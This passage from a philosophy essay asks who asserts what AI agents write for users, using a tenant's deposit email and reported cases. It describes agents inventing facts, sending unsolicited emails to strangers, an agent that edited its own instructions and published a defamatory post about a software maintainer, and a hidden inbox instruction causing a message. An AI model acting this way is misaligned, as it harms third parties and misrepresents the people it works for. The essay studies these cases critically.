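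Williams and Bayne count the philosopher Chirag Arora among those who see the machine as a conduit. Arora denies that sounding like a human speaker and serving the same purpose is enough for a machine to assert something. He thinks it more plausible that some machine utterances are proxy assertions, made on behalf of whoever designed or deployed the machine. Williams and Bayne point out that this seems to make talking clocks and thermometers proxies too.

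Whether that is a problem depends on what we want the theory to explain. Williams and Bayne want to know why a chatbot seems much more like a conversational partner than a clock does, but Ben wants to know who is answerable for the claim that cleaners came. A clock and a chatbot may well be alike in that respect, since each can convey someone else's commitment. So the comparison with clocks need not count against Arora's view. The view does leave open whether the commitment is the designer's or the deployer's, and in Ana's case the designer isn't vouching for anything to Ben.

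The interpreter option also misdescribes the email. "Ana believes that the flat was cleaned" could be true even if no cleaners came, so Ben would learn much less from it than from the sentence he received. A spokesperson who takes a position for her principal, as Ludwig describes, isn't reporting what the principal believes.

Even a proxy with a clear principal may not give Ben what he needs. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* doubts that ascribing responsibility to a chatbot's owner can fill the gap, because speakers owe their commitments to one another directly. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, also warn against holding individuals responsible for claims they haven't asserted. If Ana neither wrote nor endorsed the sentence, we shouldn't attribute it to her just because we want someone to blame.

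### What could Ben do to the software?

To assert something in its own voice, the AI agent would have to take on the commitment itself. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn give two requirements for being able to assert. The first is that an asserter's outputs have a *descriptive function*, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative. A language model trained only to predict text does not meet this requirement, because its outputs need only be probable. Further training for correctness, or for sticking to reliable sources, may give its outputs a descriptive function.

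Ana's AI agent probably passes, because people wouldn't let it handle their correspondence if what it wrote weren't usually true. The case is less clear for this email, though, because it is meant to get the deposit back, and a false sentence might do that just as well.

Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement is that people who deal with an asserter can *sanction* it. According to Williams and Bayne, this has three parts. People have to keep track of the asserter's credibility, the asserter has to be sensitive to this, and losing credibility has to be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last part with a thermometer that has a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to what they find, but they haven't punished it, and it doesn't seem to be asserting the temperature.

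There are several things Ben could do if he thought the email was false:

- He could correct it. If he replied that the flat was filthy, the AI agent might look at the records again and withdraw the claim. But the thermometer corrects itself too.
- He could block the sender. The address is Ana's, however, so she would be the one who could no longer reach him.
- He could report the message to the provider, if he knew who that was. The provider might retrain the model or restrict what it can do, which looks more like recalibration than punishment unless the model has something to lose.

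Ben probably wouldn't even sanction the software. He thinks Ana wrote the email, so if it turned out to be false, he would trust her less. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, but Ben can't do this for software he doesn't know about. The letting company could give its AI agent a name, and tenants could learn not to believe it, but the company would still bear the consequences.

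A loss of credibility could be bad for the software only if the software had interests. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests probably requires being conscious or caring about something, and they saw little reason to think that either was true of the language models of the time. A later AI agent might care about keeping its job, but an apologetic reply wouldn't establish this, since a model can learn to write apologies from text by people who were sorry.

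Butlin and Viebahn's requirement concerns what an asserter is capable of, not every occasion on which it speaks, so it allows for the fact that people often assert things when nobody can punish them. A traveller who will never come back can assert to a stranger that the bridge is closed, even though he has no reputation there to lose. He meets the requirement because other people can sanction him, even if this stranger never will.

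A better objection is that being open to blame is only one part of commitment. The other is Brandom's duty to defend or withdraw a claim, which an AI agent can often meet when Ben writes back, sometimes faster than Ana could. But as far as we know, the agent has none of the stakes Peirce had in mind. If assertion requires both parts, an AI agent that answers Ben's questions but can't bear blame does not assert.

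*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) similarly distinguishes conforming to norms from participating in them. It says the language systems of the time could only conform, because their developers had optimised them for accuracy rather than for taking part in practices such as repairing a misunderstanding. It also says that a system's provider will have to take on any "commitments" the system makes. Today's AI agents can correct themselves in conversation, so they seem closer to participating than the 2022 systems were.

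More recent evidence suggests that enforcement doesn't guide language models quite as it guides people. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes simulated communities in which language-model agents could join a debate only if they followed certain invented norms. The agents had to work out which behaviour the community enforced, but they copied irrelevant habits as well, even when the experimenters explicitly penalised unnecessary imitation. This raises a doubt about whether models follow norms *because* others enforce them. It doesn't show that they can't follow the norms of assertion, which is a much more familiar practice with plenty of examples for a model to learn from.

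Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also answers no, but for a different reason. He thinks that in the central cases of assertion, speakers pass on knowledge by cooperating, which requires *discursive respect*. A speaker has discursive respect if she gives proper weight to what her partner wants from the conversation and acts accordingly. Anyone who shows this respect in a joint activity is owed it in return, since otherwise one side would be taking advantage of the other. But we don't owe language models such respect, so Almotahari concludes that they don't have it for us and therefore can't assert.

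This argument infers what the software lacks from what we owe it, so it won't persuade anyone who is unsure what we owe it. But the idea of discursive respect fits Ben's situation. An AI agent working for Ana may consider what Ben wants to know only as a means of getting her money back. Human negotiators can be just as calculating and still make assertions, but Almotahari can reply that they are at least capable of cooperating with the other side.

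We could also change the theory of assertion to suit machines. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests that existing theories are too closely tied to human speakers, and that a more abstract notion of assertion could apply to machines. Williams and Bayne answer that somebody would first have to develop such a theory and show that it is better than the existing ones. Even if the software had "asserted" something about the cleaning under a new definition that didn't involve blame, Ben would still have to find out whether Ana was answerable for it.

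### Toddlers and make-believe

Williams and Bayne think the choice between asserting and not asserting is too crude. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" is doing something very like asserting that she went to the zoo, but she may only partly understand her words and has little idea of her own credibility. They call this *proto-assertion* and argue that chatbots do it too, though with different strengths and weaknesses from a toddler's. Chatbots can defend their claims and switch between stating facts and telling stories, but people can't fully sanction them. The thermometer with the complaints button doesn't qualify, because it can't explain its readings or do anything else with language.

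This is a sensible description of what the software can do, since abilities often develop gradually, but commitments to other people are harder to divide. If a toddler told Ben that cleaners had come, he would ask a parent about it rather than think the toddler owed him a partial explanation. So even if the AI agent is a proto-asserter, Ben still needs a full asserter to answer for the claim.

Another proposal, from Fintan Mallory, is that chatbots don't assert anything and we only pretend that they do. On this view, someone who talks to a chatbot is playing make-believe with it, as a child does when she treats a cardboard box as a fire engine. This might be true of a user who types questions to a chatbot for fun. It doesn't fit Ben well, because he thinks he is reading a letter from his former tenant and hasn't joined in any pretence. Ana isn't pretending either when she reads a message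 demanding £240, even if she knows that the letting company's software wrote it.

### "I have checked her records"

So far, the email to Ben has looked as though Ana wrote it. Suppose that it said this instead:

"I am Ana's AI assistant. I have checked her records. The flat was cleaned on 3 June."

The word "I" now refers to the software. By Ludwig's test, this makes the message more like a press officer's statement than a ghostwritten letter. The wording also tells Ben that he is dealing with something presented as speaking for Ana, and she can assert things through a proxy only if he knows that.

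The first sentence is the easiest to attribute to Ana. If she set up the AI agent to write to people for her, she has good reason to want it to introduce itself, and she can confirm to Ben that it is hers. But if she didn't realise that it would write to anyone, she may not even know that she has an assistant.

The second sentence reports something the software did. Ana may not know whether it checked her records, and it could have written the sentence without opening them. If a human assistant had written the sentence, he, not Ana, would be asserting that he had checked the records. If he hadn't checked them, he would have lied, even if Ana knew nothing about it.

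Spokespersons often make remarks like this. At a press conference, a spokesperson may call on reporters by name, make jokes and give her own opinion between statements of official policy. Ludwig holds that she speaks in her own voice in those remarks and is responsible for them, while her principal is responsible for the rest. It can be hard to tell which remarks are her own. When Sarah Huckabee Sanders, speaking for Donald Trump, was asked on television whether he rejected Obama's denial about the wiretapping, she replied that *she* wasn't buying it. She also said that she couldn't speak for the president on whether he believed the accusation. Ludwig thinks this let her spread the idea while leaving the administration free to deny that it was the official view.

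An AI agent's message has the same two voices, but one of them may have no speaker. If the software can't assert anything in its own voice, then "I have checked her records" isn't its assertion, even though "I" refers to the software. There are two other ways to understand the sentence.

One possibility is that Ana asserts the sentence. If she knew that the AI agent would tell people how it had reached its conclusions, she has let it make those statements for her as well. Ben could then ask her to find out which records the agent had checked, and she would have to correct the sentence if it hadn't checked any. She can assert the sentence even though "I" refers to the agent. A shop can put an "I am out of order" sign on a machine, and customers will understand that the shop is telling them about the machine.

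The other possibility is that nobody asserts the sentence. If Ana had no idea that the AI agent would describe its own activities, the sentence is more like a printer's "Ink low" message, which signals something about the printer's state. People may have good reason to believe the message, but nobody has vouched for it. The AI agent's sentence is less reliable than the printer's message, which normally depends on a sensor, because a language model can produce "I have checked" whether or not it has checked anything. Ana could still tell Ben that the sentence was false, but she would be correcting a mistake that concerns her, as she might correct a wrong date on a bank's letter, rather than retracting a claim of her own.

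The third sentence, about the cleaning, also changes in the new message, because Ana now seems to have a second speaker to whom she could attribute the details. She could tell Ben that she wanted her deposit back but that her assistant had added the date, as the State Department could attribute some of the wording to Marie Harf. Because the sentence comes straight after "I have checked her records", it could even mean only that Ana's records show a cleaning on that date.

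But Ana can leave responsibility for the details to her spokesperson only if the spokesperson can take it. A human assistant who got the date wrong would have to explain himself. If the AI agent can't answer for the date, Ana doesn't share the responsibility by attributing the claim to the software, and Ben is left with a claim that no one has to defend. So a user who understood that her AI agent would state facts to people on her behalf should count as asserting them, whether the message calls her "I" or "Ana". If she didn't understand this, the introduction at the top of the message doesn't change her position, and the sentence about the cleaning may be nobody's assertion.

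### What if the software has to be honest with Ben?

A developer might train its AI agents to be honest with recipients as well as users. Suppose Ana's provider has done this, so her agent is meant to tell Ben only what its evidence supports. The agent may then seem to speak for itself, because we expect people who make assertions to be honest.

However, we can require people to be accurate about claims they don't assert. A court interpreter has to translate a witness's evidence faithfully, but the witness is the one testifying. A press officer might refuse on principle to read out a statement she knows is false, but if she reads out a true one, it is still her employer's statement. Similarly, an AI agent that refused to tell Ben that a cleaning had happened when it hadn't would have prevented a false assertion without asserting anything itself.

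A rule about honesty has some bearing on whether the software can assert. The provider may give the model's sentences a descriptive function by training it to follow the rule, and such a function is the first of Butlin and Viebahn's requirements. The rule also provides a norm that the software could be designed to depart from, as in Nickel's coffee shop example. But the rule doesn't give the software anything to lose, so it doesn't help the software meet the second requirement.

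The rule doesn't change the provider's position either. If the provider had told the public that its AI agents are honest with everyone they write to, Ben could complain that this was false, but the provider still wouldn't have made the claim about the cleaning.

The rule would be most useful for sentences like "I have checked her records", because Ana may be unable to tell when such a sentence is false. A human assistant who makes such a claim risks his own reputation. When software writes the sentence, its truth may depend mainly on the provider's training, and if that training fails, Ben may find that nobody vouched for what he was told.

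## Who asserts when the AI agent exceeds its instructions?

Human proxies exceed their instructions too. An estate agent may accept an offer that the seller told him to refuse, and someone must then work out whether the seller is committed. Two of the emails to Ben raise the same problem. In version 5, the AI agent wrote to him even though Ana had told it not to. In version 4, she wanted it to write, but it invented the cleaning, and she might protest that she never asked for that.

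### Permission and power

Garcia-Godinez thinks the answer depends on what the principal gave the proxy. If you let a friend use your garden, you give her permission, which removes an obstacle to something she could have done anyway. If you authorise an estate agent to sell your house, you transfer a *power*, because he can now do something that only you could do before. You can only transfer a power you have, so you can't authorise anyone to sell somebody else's house.

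On this account, an action by proxy consists of two events. The principal grants a power, and the proxy uses it. The principal is the *author* of what the proxy does within that power, and the proxy is the author of anything he does beyond it. A company that authorises its spokesperson to announce new product safeguards is therefore the author of her announcement. But if she disregards relevant information or follows her instructions negligently, Garcia-Godinez attributes the announcement to her.

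He assigns blame separately from authorship. Suppose a seller and her estate agent both know, or ought to know, that a property is defective. The seller is the author of the sale, but both are to blame, since it took both to bring it about. Who owes compensation mostly depends on who the author is. The principal compensates outsiders if the proxy stayed within his power, and the proxy has to compensate the principal if the proxy exceeded it. Even then, the principal may be liable for poor supervision. Ana could likewise be at fault for the email in version 5 without being the author of any of it, perhaps because she left the software able to send mail.

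Like Ludwig, Garcia-Godinez requires the proxy to be an agent that can act intentionally and accept its role. A dog can't be its owner's proxy, because nobody can authorise a dog to do anything. If the dog bites someone, the owner may have to pay because he owns the dog, but the bite doesn't count as his act.

If AI agents, like the dog, can't act intentionally, Ana's commitment to their emails must come from something else, such as an informed standing permission. His rule about proxies who exceed their power also fails. Under that rule, a spokesperson who exceeds her power becomes the author of what she said, so somebody always answers for it, but there may be nobody to answer for what software says when it exceeds its instructions.

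### "That was wrong" and "I never said that"

Ludwig has rules for when a principal may disavow a proxy's words. The clearest case is a spokesperson with a fixed script, whose principal can disavow anything she says that isn't in it. If she may choose her own words, he can still disavow whatever clearly contradicts what he told her to convey, and any details more specific than he intended. In April 2017, Donald Trump's spokesman Sean Spicer claimed that even Hitler hadn't sunk to using chemical weapons. Ludwig notes that people didn't take the Trump administration to be committed to this. He admits that the limits of a spokesperson's authority are often vague, and that principals benefit because they can edit the record afterwards.

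The word "disavow" covers two responses. Ana could write to Ben, "I'm sorry, that was wrong, no cleaners came", which withdraws a claim she accepts as hers. Or she could write, "I never told you that", which disowns it. Ana can withdraw her own claim whenever she finds a mistake, but she can disown a claim only if it was never hers. When Cursor's founder denied the policy that a support bot had invented, his words could be read either way.

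In version 5, Ana can disown the whole email, even if she has a receipt that supports it, because she had ruled out any message to Ben. The email carries her name, but Ludwig distinguishes acting in someone's name from being her proxy. A court-appointed guardian may buy and sell property in a child's name, yet we don't say the child bought or sold anything, because the child never authorised the guardian. The AI agent has an even weaker claim to speak for Ana, since the guardian at least has the court's authority.

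A change of mind makes the case harder. Garcia-Godinez imagines a company that withdraws its spokesperson's authority to discuss prices. If she reveals a price without knowing this, the company may argue that it isn't liable. Suppose Ana told the AI agent to write to Ben next week, then decided against it. If she told the agent to stop and it sent the email anyway, she is in much the same position as in version 5. If she forgot to cancel the task, the email still goes out with her authority because she never withdrew it.

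A principal may also endorse a statement that went too far, which is called *ratification*. Ludwig says that the principal then stands behind the words as if he had specifically intended them, but can't change the fact that he hadn't. This affects what we can blame him for. Suppose the AI agent sends Ben the invented claim on Monday. Ana finds it on Wednesday, knows that no cleaners came, and writes, "As my email says, the flat was professionally cleaned." She is lying on Wednesday but wasn't on Monday, when she didn't know the email existed. She can take on responsibility for Monday's words without having intended them at the time.

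Ana may ratify the email by saying nothing. Ludwig suggests that in many contexts silence counts as endorsement, provided it is clear that the principal knows what the proxy said and has had a chance to disavow it. The copy in Ana's Sent folder doesn't make this clear, because she may not have looked there. Suppose, though, that Ben replies, "Since you had it professionally cleaned, I'll return the full deposit", and Ana reads this and waits for the money. Her silence then endorses the claim, even in version 5, and she could hardly disown the email later and keep the money it got her.

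### Does "get my deposit back" rule out making things up?

Ana's instruction in version 4 didn't mention facts, but she could argue that it didn't need to, because people leave a great deal unsaid when they give someone a job. A father who sends his daughter out for flour doesn't have to tell her not to steal it. By the same reasoning, every instruction to write a letter implicitly excludes inventing its contents, so the sentence about the cleaning exceeded the AI agent's authority and isn't Ana's assertion. Garcia-Godinez's view of the negligent spokesperson supports her. Lackey, by contrast, thinks a group still asserts what its authorised spokesperson gets wrong through negligence.

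Lackey's view gives the better answer about who has asserted something. Some instructions define a role, and others concern how well to perform it. Suppose the letting company tells a clerk to answer tenants' questions about repairs and to get the figures right. She would go beyond her role if she offered a tenant a job. If she quoted the wrong repair cost, she would be performing her role badly, and the company would still have to correct or defend the figure.

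If accuracy were a limit on an AI agent's authority, a company could also write "Never state anything false" in its instructions and then disown every mistake the agent made.

Garcia-Godinez's rule still makes sense as a rule about what the proxy owes the principal. A company can ask a careless spokesperson to compensate it for her error without publicly disowning the announcement. Ana can't recover anything from the software, though she may have a complaint against its provider.

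Some claims that an AI agent invents do go beyond its job. If the agent tried to recover the deposit by accusing Ben of tax fraud, Ana could disown the accusation, because asking for a deposit back doesn't involve accusing people of crimes. A false claim that Ben had ignored a broken boiler is harder to classify. It might be part of an ordinary argument between a tenant and a landlord, or it might start a dispute that Ana never wanted.

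The fact that it isn't legitimate to deceive your landlord doesn't by itself prevent the invention from being Ana's. Garcia-Godinez holds that a principal can't authorise what she couldn't legitimately do herself. But if that ruled out deception, nobody could ever lie through a spokesperson, and Nixon couldn't have lied through his even if he had known that the denial was false. Garcia-Godinez doesn't need to accept this conclusion, because in his own example the owner of the defective property acts wrongly through her estate agent and still sells it. Similarly, Ana has the power to make statements to Ben about her flat, and a false statement misuses that power but still falls within it.

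Now suppose Ana knew that AI agents sometimes invent things. If she let the software state facts in her name, knowing that some of them might be false, she can't disown a statement just because it turned out to be false. Garcia-Godinez similarly bases responsibility on the risks that people accept when they decide to act through others. Knowing that something may happen still isn't the same as authorising it. A shopkeeper who knows that cashiers occasionally steal doesn't authorise theft by hiring one. But stealing isn't part of serving customers, whereas the invented sentence is part of the email that Ana wanted.

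A user who thought the software could only quote her records has a better case for disowning the sentence. Someone who avoided reading the warnings usually has a weaker case, because she understood enough to suspect a problem.

### A thank-you note to Rob Pike

Ana's AI agent writes as Ana, but in two recent cases, AI agents wrote to or about strangers under their own names. The people who ran them later explained what they had and hadn't asked the agents to do.

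On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, received an email thanking him for more than forty years of work. It was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", followed by the name of a project, AI Village. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed what happened from the project's published logs. The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, which gives AI agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. That day's goal was "Do random acts of kindness."

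The goal mentioned neither Pike nor email. The AI agent found Pike's address in the public record of a change to Go's code, wrote six paragraphs about his achievements and sent them through Gmail. It had already written to two other well-known programmers that day. It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes AI Village's own summary, which says the agents took the goal to mean sending "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers".

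Pike wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Adam Binksmith, whom Gizmodo identifies as Sage's director, replied to Willison that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and should probably have done so sooner. There had been warnings that autumn, when AI Village's agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or inventions, although the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

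Unlike the email in version 5, the email to Pike didn't break an instruction, because nobody had yet told the agents not to write to strangers, and thanking someone is a fairly ordinary act of kindness. But an agent can stay within its instructions without speaking for whoever gave them. Sage wanted to see what its agents would do with a vague goal. In Garcia-Godinez's terms, Sage permitted them to write to people but didn't give them the power to thank Pike on its behalf.

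Binksmith's reply fits this reading. He answered for the email reaching Pike and for the lack of a rule against it. He didn't defend or withdraw anything in it, such as its claim that the best solutions often come from removing complexity. Nobody had much reason to ask him to, since the email mostly told Pike about his own career. The email expressed gratitude that nobody felt. Binksmith could have thanked Pike himself afterwards, but this new thank-you wouldn't have made the first one sincere.

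The signature also confused people about whom to blame. Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would email someone this way. Anthropic made the model named in the signature but had nothing to do with running the experiment.

### A post about Scott Shambaugh

The second case involved Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, according to Willison (2026), a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun asked the project to accept a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw under the name MJ Rathbun. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

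A follow-up under the agent's name, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun 2026), describes how this happened. After Shambaugh explained that the task was meant for human contributors, the agent searched his past work and found that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, while the agent's own rejected change achieved 36%. It then wrote and published what it called a "scathing blog post". One of the "key arguments" it lists is that Shambaugh had acted out of "ego and insecurity".

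The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a follow-up on Shambaugh's site, The Shamblog, quotes this operator at length. The agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When it reported that someone had commented, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied having ordered the attack or having read the post before it went up. Taken literally, one line of the statement means that the operator did tell the agent "what to say or how to respond", but the word "not" is probably missing.

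After the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent published an apology, but the original post stayed up and the operator kept the agent running for six days. The Decoder reports that the operator also apologised to Shambaugh, who found the apology half-hearted.

It is hard to say whether the agent exceeded its instructions. A file describing its personality included "Don't stand down" and an instruction to champion free speech, but also "Don't be an asshole." The agent was allowed to edit this file, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" was added. A press officer can't normally extend her own authority by rewriting her job description, but the operator had let the agent do this, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions.

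Shambaugh can't verify the operator's story either. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI agent.

### Who accused Shambaugh of insecurity?

If the operator ordered or approved the post, then the operator asserted, under the pseudonym MJ Rathbun, that Shambaugh was insecure. An author who uses a pen name still makes the claims in her articles, and it doesn't matter that software generated the words.

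If the operator's account is true, this verdict is much less plausible. The operator did tell the agent to blog and to answer people without asking first. But it doesn't follow from this permission to publish that the agent had the power to commit the operator to what it published. Unlike Ana's email, which presents her as the speaker, the post presented MJ Rathbun as its author and gave readers no one else to hold to its claims.

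Knowingly leaving the post online was a further wrong by the operator, but this silence didn't make the accusation the operator's. Ludwig's rule on ratification by silence covers what a proxy says on a principal's behalf, and it must be clear that the principal knows about it. Readers had never heard of the operator, so they couldn't treat the operator's silence as agreement.

This AI agent is a better candidate for the asserter than Ana's agent. It wrote as "I", under a name that people could learn to distrust, and it gave reasons for the accusation and later apologised. Anyone who thinks that defending and withdrawing claims is enough for assertion could say that the agent asserted the accusation. But if an asserter must also have something to lose, the agent probably doesn't qualify. Its account is no longer active on GitHub, and we have no good evidence that this was bad for the software.

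That leaves the verdict that nobody asserted it. On the operator's account, this is the most plausible of the three, given the doubts about whether software can assert anything in its own voice. But a false accusation can damage someone's reputation whether or not anybody asserted it, and under this verdict an operator could apparently avoid all responsibility by giving the software a name and staying anonymous.

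But an operator can be responsible for a message being published without having asserted what it says, just as a dog's owner has to pay for a bite. This operator built the agent, told it to blog, told it not to ask before responding, and left the post up. Shambaugh can blame the operator for this and demand that the post come down, and he may have a claim to compensation. But he can't reasonably ask the operator for evidence that he, Shambaugh, is insecure, because the operator never claimed that. Someone who had claimed it would owe him evidence or a retraction.

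Shambaugh writes that the exact scenario doesn't really matter, because either way the case shows that personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace. He is right about the danger to other people, but the scenario does affect what the operator owes him. An operator who directed the attack would have to retract the accusation, not just apologise for poor supervision.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used invented identities in messages to a maintainer. An invented person can't authorise, ratify or disown a message. Unless a real person was using the identities as pseudonyms, there was no principal for the messages to commit, though whoever ran the agent may still have been responsible for them.

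In version 5 the name on the email belongs to a real person, but Ana didn't authorise the message. Unless she later ratifies it, she hasn't asserted that the flat was cleaned, and if the software can't assert anything, nobody has. The same is true if an outsider caused the email by hiding an instruction in her inbox. The outsider is responsible for the email, much as a forger is responsible for a letter, but Ana may share the blame if she could have blocked the software from sending mail and didn't. Once she discovers the email, she has to tell Ben that it wasn't hers, because he can't find that out himself.

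## Does the recipient's entitlement to rely depend on who asserts?

Ben has to decide whether to return Ana's deposit, and he has only the email to go on. Who asserts what the email says could affect his grounds for believing it but not his standing to hold someone to account, or the other way round, so it is best to consider the two separately, starting with belief.

### Grounds for believing an email

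Philosophers disagree about what justifies us in believing what other people tell us, which they call *testimony*. *Reductionists* treat it as a kind of evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they think a hearer needs positive reasons to expect the testimony to be reliable, and these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Ben might reason that cleaners probably came, because Ana always paid her rent when she said she would and tenants rarely lie about things a landlord can check.

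This reasoning doesn't require anyone to have asserted the sentence. Ben could reason the same way from a printout if printouts of that kind were usually right. He also has the same reasons in versions 1, 3 and 4, because the email looks the same to him. But his reasons are mostly about Ana. Her honesty is good evidence for a sentence she dictated, as in version 1, and much weaker evidence for one that software composed while she was at work. In version 3 Ben reasonably believes something true, but his belief rests on a mistake about where the sentence came from, so it is doubtful whether he *knows* that cleaners came.

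*Reliabilists* evaluate a belief by how reliably it was produced. Sanford Goldberg gives an example in which Fred, whom Wilma has known for years as a truthful man, tells her that Barney spent all day at a stonecutters' conference. In one case Fred knows this, and in the other he has made it up but Barney happens to have been there. Wilma is equally careful both times, yet she seems to gain knowledge only when Fred knows. Goldberg concludes that the speaker's part of the process matters as well as the hearer's.

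Versions 3 and 4 are a similar pair. Even if cleaners had by chance come in version 4, Ben wouldn't know it from an email that the AI agent had made up. Reliabilism can explain this without an asserter, since on that view knowledge depends only on whether the process tends to produce true sentences. But it isn't obvious which process to assess. The same software with the same settings wrote both emails, so if the process is "this agent writing about deposits", they are equally reliable. If it is "this agent reporting what a receipt says", only version 3's email came from that process. The narrower description seems more useful, because an agent could be very accurate when it has a record to copy and inaccurate when it doesn't.

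Lackey argues that we learn from speakers' statements and not from their beliefs. In her example, a creationist teacher called Stella tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella has read the textbooks but doesn't believe them. Her pupils can still come to know this from her, although she doesn't know it herself. If Lackey is right, Ben can learn about the cleaning from an AI agent whether or not the agent believes anything. Stella is a good source because she follows the textbooks, much as the agent in version 3 follows the receipt, but the agent in version 4 has no source to follow.

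Lackey's example is an objection to the view that testimony can only pass on knowledge the speaker already has. That view does need a speaker with a mind, and version 3 is a problem for it. Ana presumably remembers the cleaners coming, but her memory played no part in composing the sentence, so it is hard to see how the email could have passed her knowledge on.

### Innocent until proven false

Tyler Burge holds that we don't need to collect evidence about a speaker before accepting what they say. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman 2005) quotes his principle, which begins "A person is entitled to accept as true something that is presented as true". The person also has to understand it and have no stronger reasons against accepting it. Ben understands the email and sees nothing wrong with it, so he appears to be entitled to accept it in versions 1, 3 and 4. In version 4 this leads him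 to accept something made up, but Burge's principle entitles him to accept the email only until he learns of stronger reasons not to.

Whether the principle needs an asserter depends on what "presented as true" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion describes a weak sense in which even an obsolete label on a bottle presents something as true. If the principle uses this weak sense, Ben may accept any plain statement that reaches him, whoever or whatever produced it. The principle would then be very generous, since it would apply to old labels too. If it requires the force of an assertion, Ben's entitlement depends on whether Ana authorised the email, which he can't see.

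In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid defended trusting testimony by default because he thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, and that hearers are naturally disposed to believe them, with some sense of when not to. A language model may also tend to produce true sentences, but this tendency would come from its training, and we would have to check how strong it was. Ben's sense of when a person is lying may not help him with software.

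Lackey gives an example in which the default seems too permissive. Someone sees aliens drop a notebook in which they seem to have written, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it seems irrational when she knows nothing about the aliens' habits. People know more about AI agents than about aliens, so an email that openly came from an agent would be a much less extreme case. Still, its recipients would be relying on what they knew about such software, which is the sort of positive reason that reductionists require.

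### Taking Ana's word for it

On the *assurance view*, these accounts leave out what is special about being told something. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker's statement is a reason to believe her because she explicitly assumes responsibility for its truth. Unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence that someone was in a room even if he left it by accident, an assurance has to be given deliberately. Some defenders of the view conclude that an assurance isn't evidence at all.

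Hinchman distinguishes *telling* someone a fact from merely asserting it in his presence. Roughly, a speaker tells a hearer something if she asserts it intending that his recognition of her intention will give him access to a reason to believe it, and he does recognise that intention. He gains the reason only if he accepts her invitation to trust her, and other things he knows may defeat that reason.

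In one of Hinchman's examples, a man thinks his partner has been cruel to her mother. If he tells her so, she can demand that he justify it, so he muses aloud instead, as if talking to himself. She can still learn what he thinks, but she has no special right to make him defend it. Similarly, a person who adds "don't take my word for it" to a claim and names a book still asserts the claim but no longer invites her listener to trust her about it.

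On this view, Ben's grounds for belief depend on who asserts. In version 1 Ana intends Ben to take her word that cleaners came, and he recognises this. In version 3 she has no intention about 3 June, so he has none to recognise. But if she understood what she was permitting, she did intend people to take her word for the facts in her emails, and one could extend Hinchman's account to count this as an open invitation. If she didn't understand, what Ben received only looks like an invitation.

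Hinchman supports his account by considering when people feel slighted. If a woman tells a man the time and he ignores her, she can fairly feel slighted, but not if he doubts her watch because he saw her bang it against a lamp-post. Ana could feel slighted if Ben refused to believe the sentence she dictated in version 1. In version 3, she might not know what he was refusing to believe until she checked her Sent folder. If Ben knew that software had written the email, he could ask for a receipt without insulting Ana, because he would be doubting the software, as the man doubts the watch.

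An open invitation would cover version 4 too, so the assurance view gives Ben as much reason to believe the invented sentence as the one based on a receipt. Its defenders can answer that trust also has to be well placed. Nickel explains in *Assurance views of testimony* that they often combine assurance with an account of trust, which may require that the speaker is honest and competent and that the hearer has reason to expect this. But Ana can be perfectly honest and know everything about her flat without this affecting a sentence she didn't write or check.

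Lackey uses a case of eavesdropping to raise a more general objection. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at spotting a lie. Your friend assured only you, yet your belief seems no better supported than hers. Likewise, if Ben's wife reads the email over his shoulder, she has as much reason as he does to think that cleaners came.

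Nickel adds the case of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who was revealed in 2011 to have based much of his work on fraudulent data. His assurances had every outward sign of quality, since he was a highly trained scientist with published work and a reputation to lose. The colleagues and doctoral students who believed him may have been entitled to take his word, but that did not make his claims true.

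Still, assurance can affect accuracy indirectly. Nickel says that a speaker who knows she may have to justify a claim will try to make only well-supported ones, so a hearer who understands this has an extra reason to believe her. This works normally in version 1. In version 3, Ana never sees the sentence, so the prospect of having to answer for the email can only make her careful about which software she uses and whether she leaves approval switched on. A letting company could do more, for example by checking a sample of its agent's messages each week.

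Nickel also takes from Hinchman the idea that a good speaker adjusts her assurance to what the hearer needs. Serena might think some leftovers are still edible, but Henrik has just had food poisoning and wants to be surer than she would. If she tells him they are edible, she should have his standards in mind, whereas a machine that read her thoughts would report only her judgment by her own standards. Similarly, Ana may know that Ben doesn't count a flat as professionally cleaned unless someone has shampooed the carpets. An AI agent that finds a receipt for two hours' cleaning could report it accurately and still mislead him.

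So an assurance gives Ben more reason to believe the email only if it makes someone take more care over what the email says. The eavesdropper and Stapel cases make it hard to see how else it could support his belief. The assurance view is much stronger as an account of why Ben may demand an explanation from Ana when his wife perhaps may not.

### Same asserter, different odds

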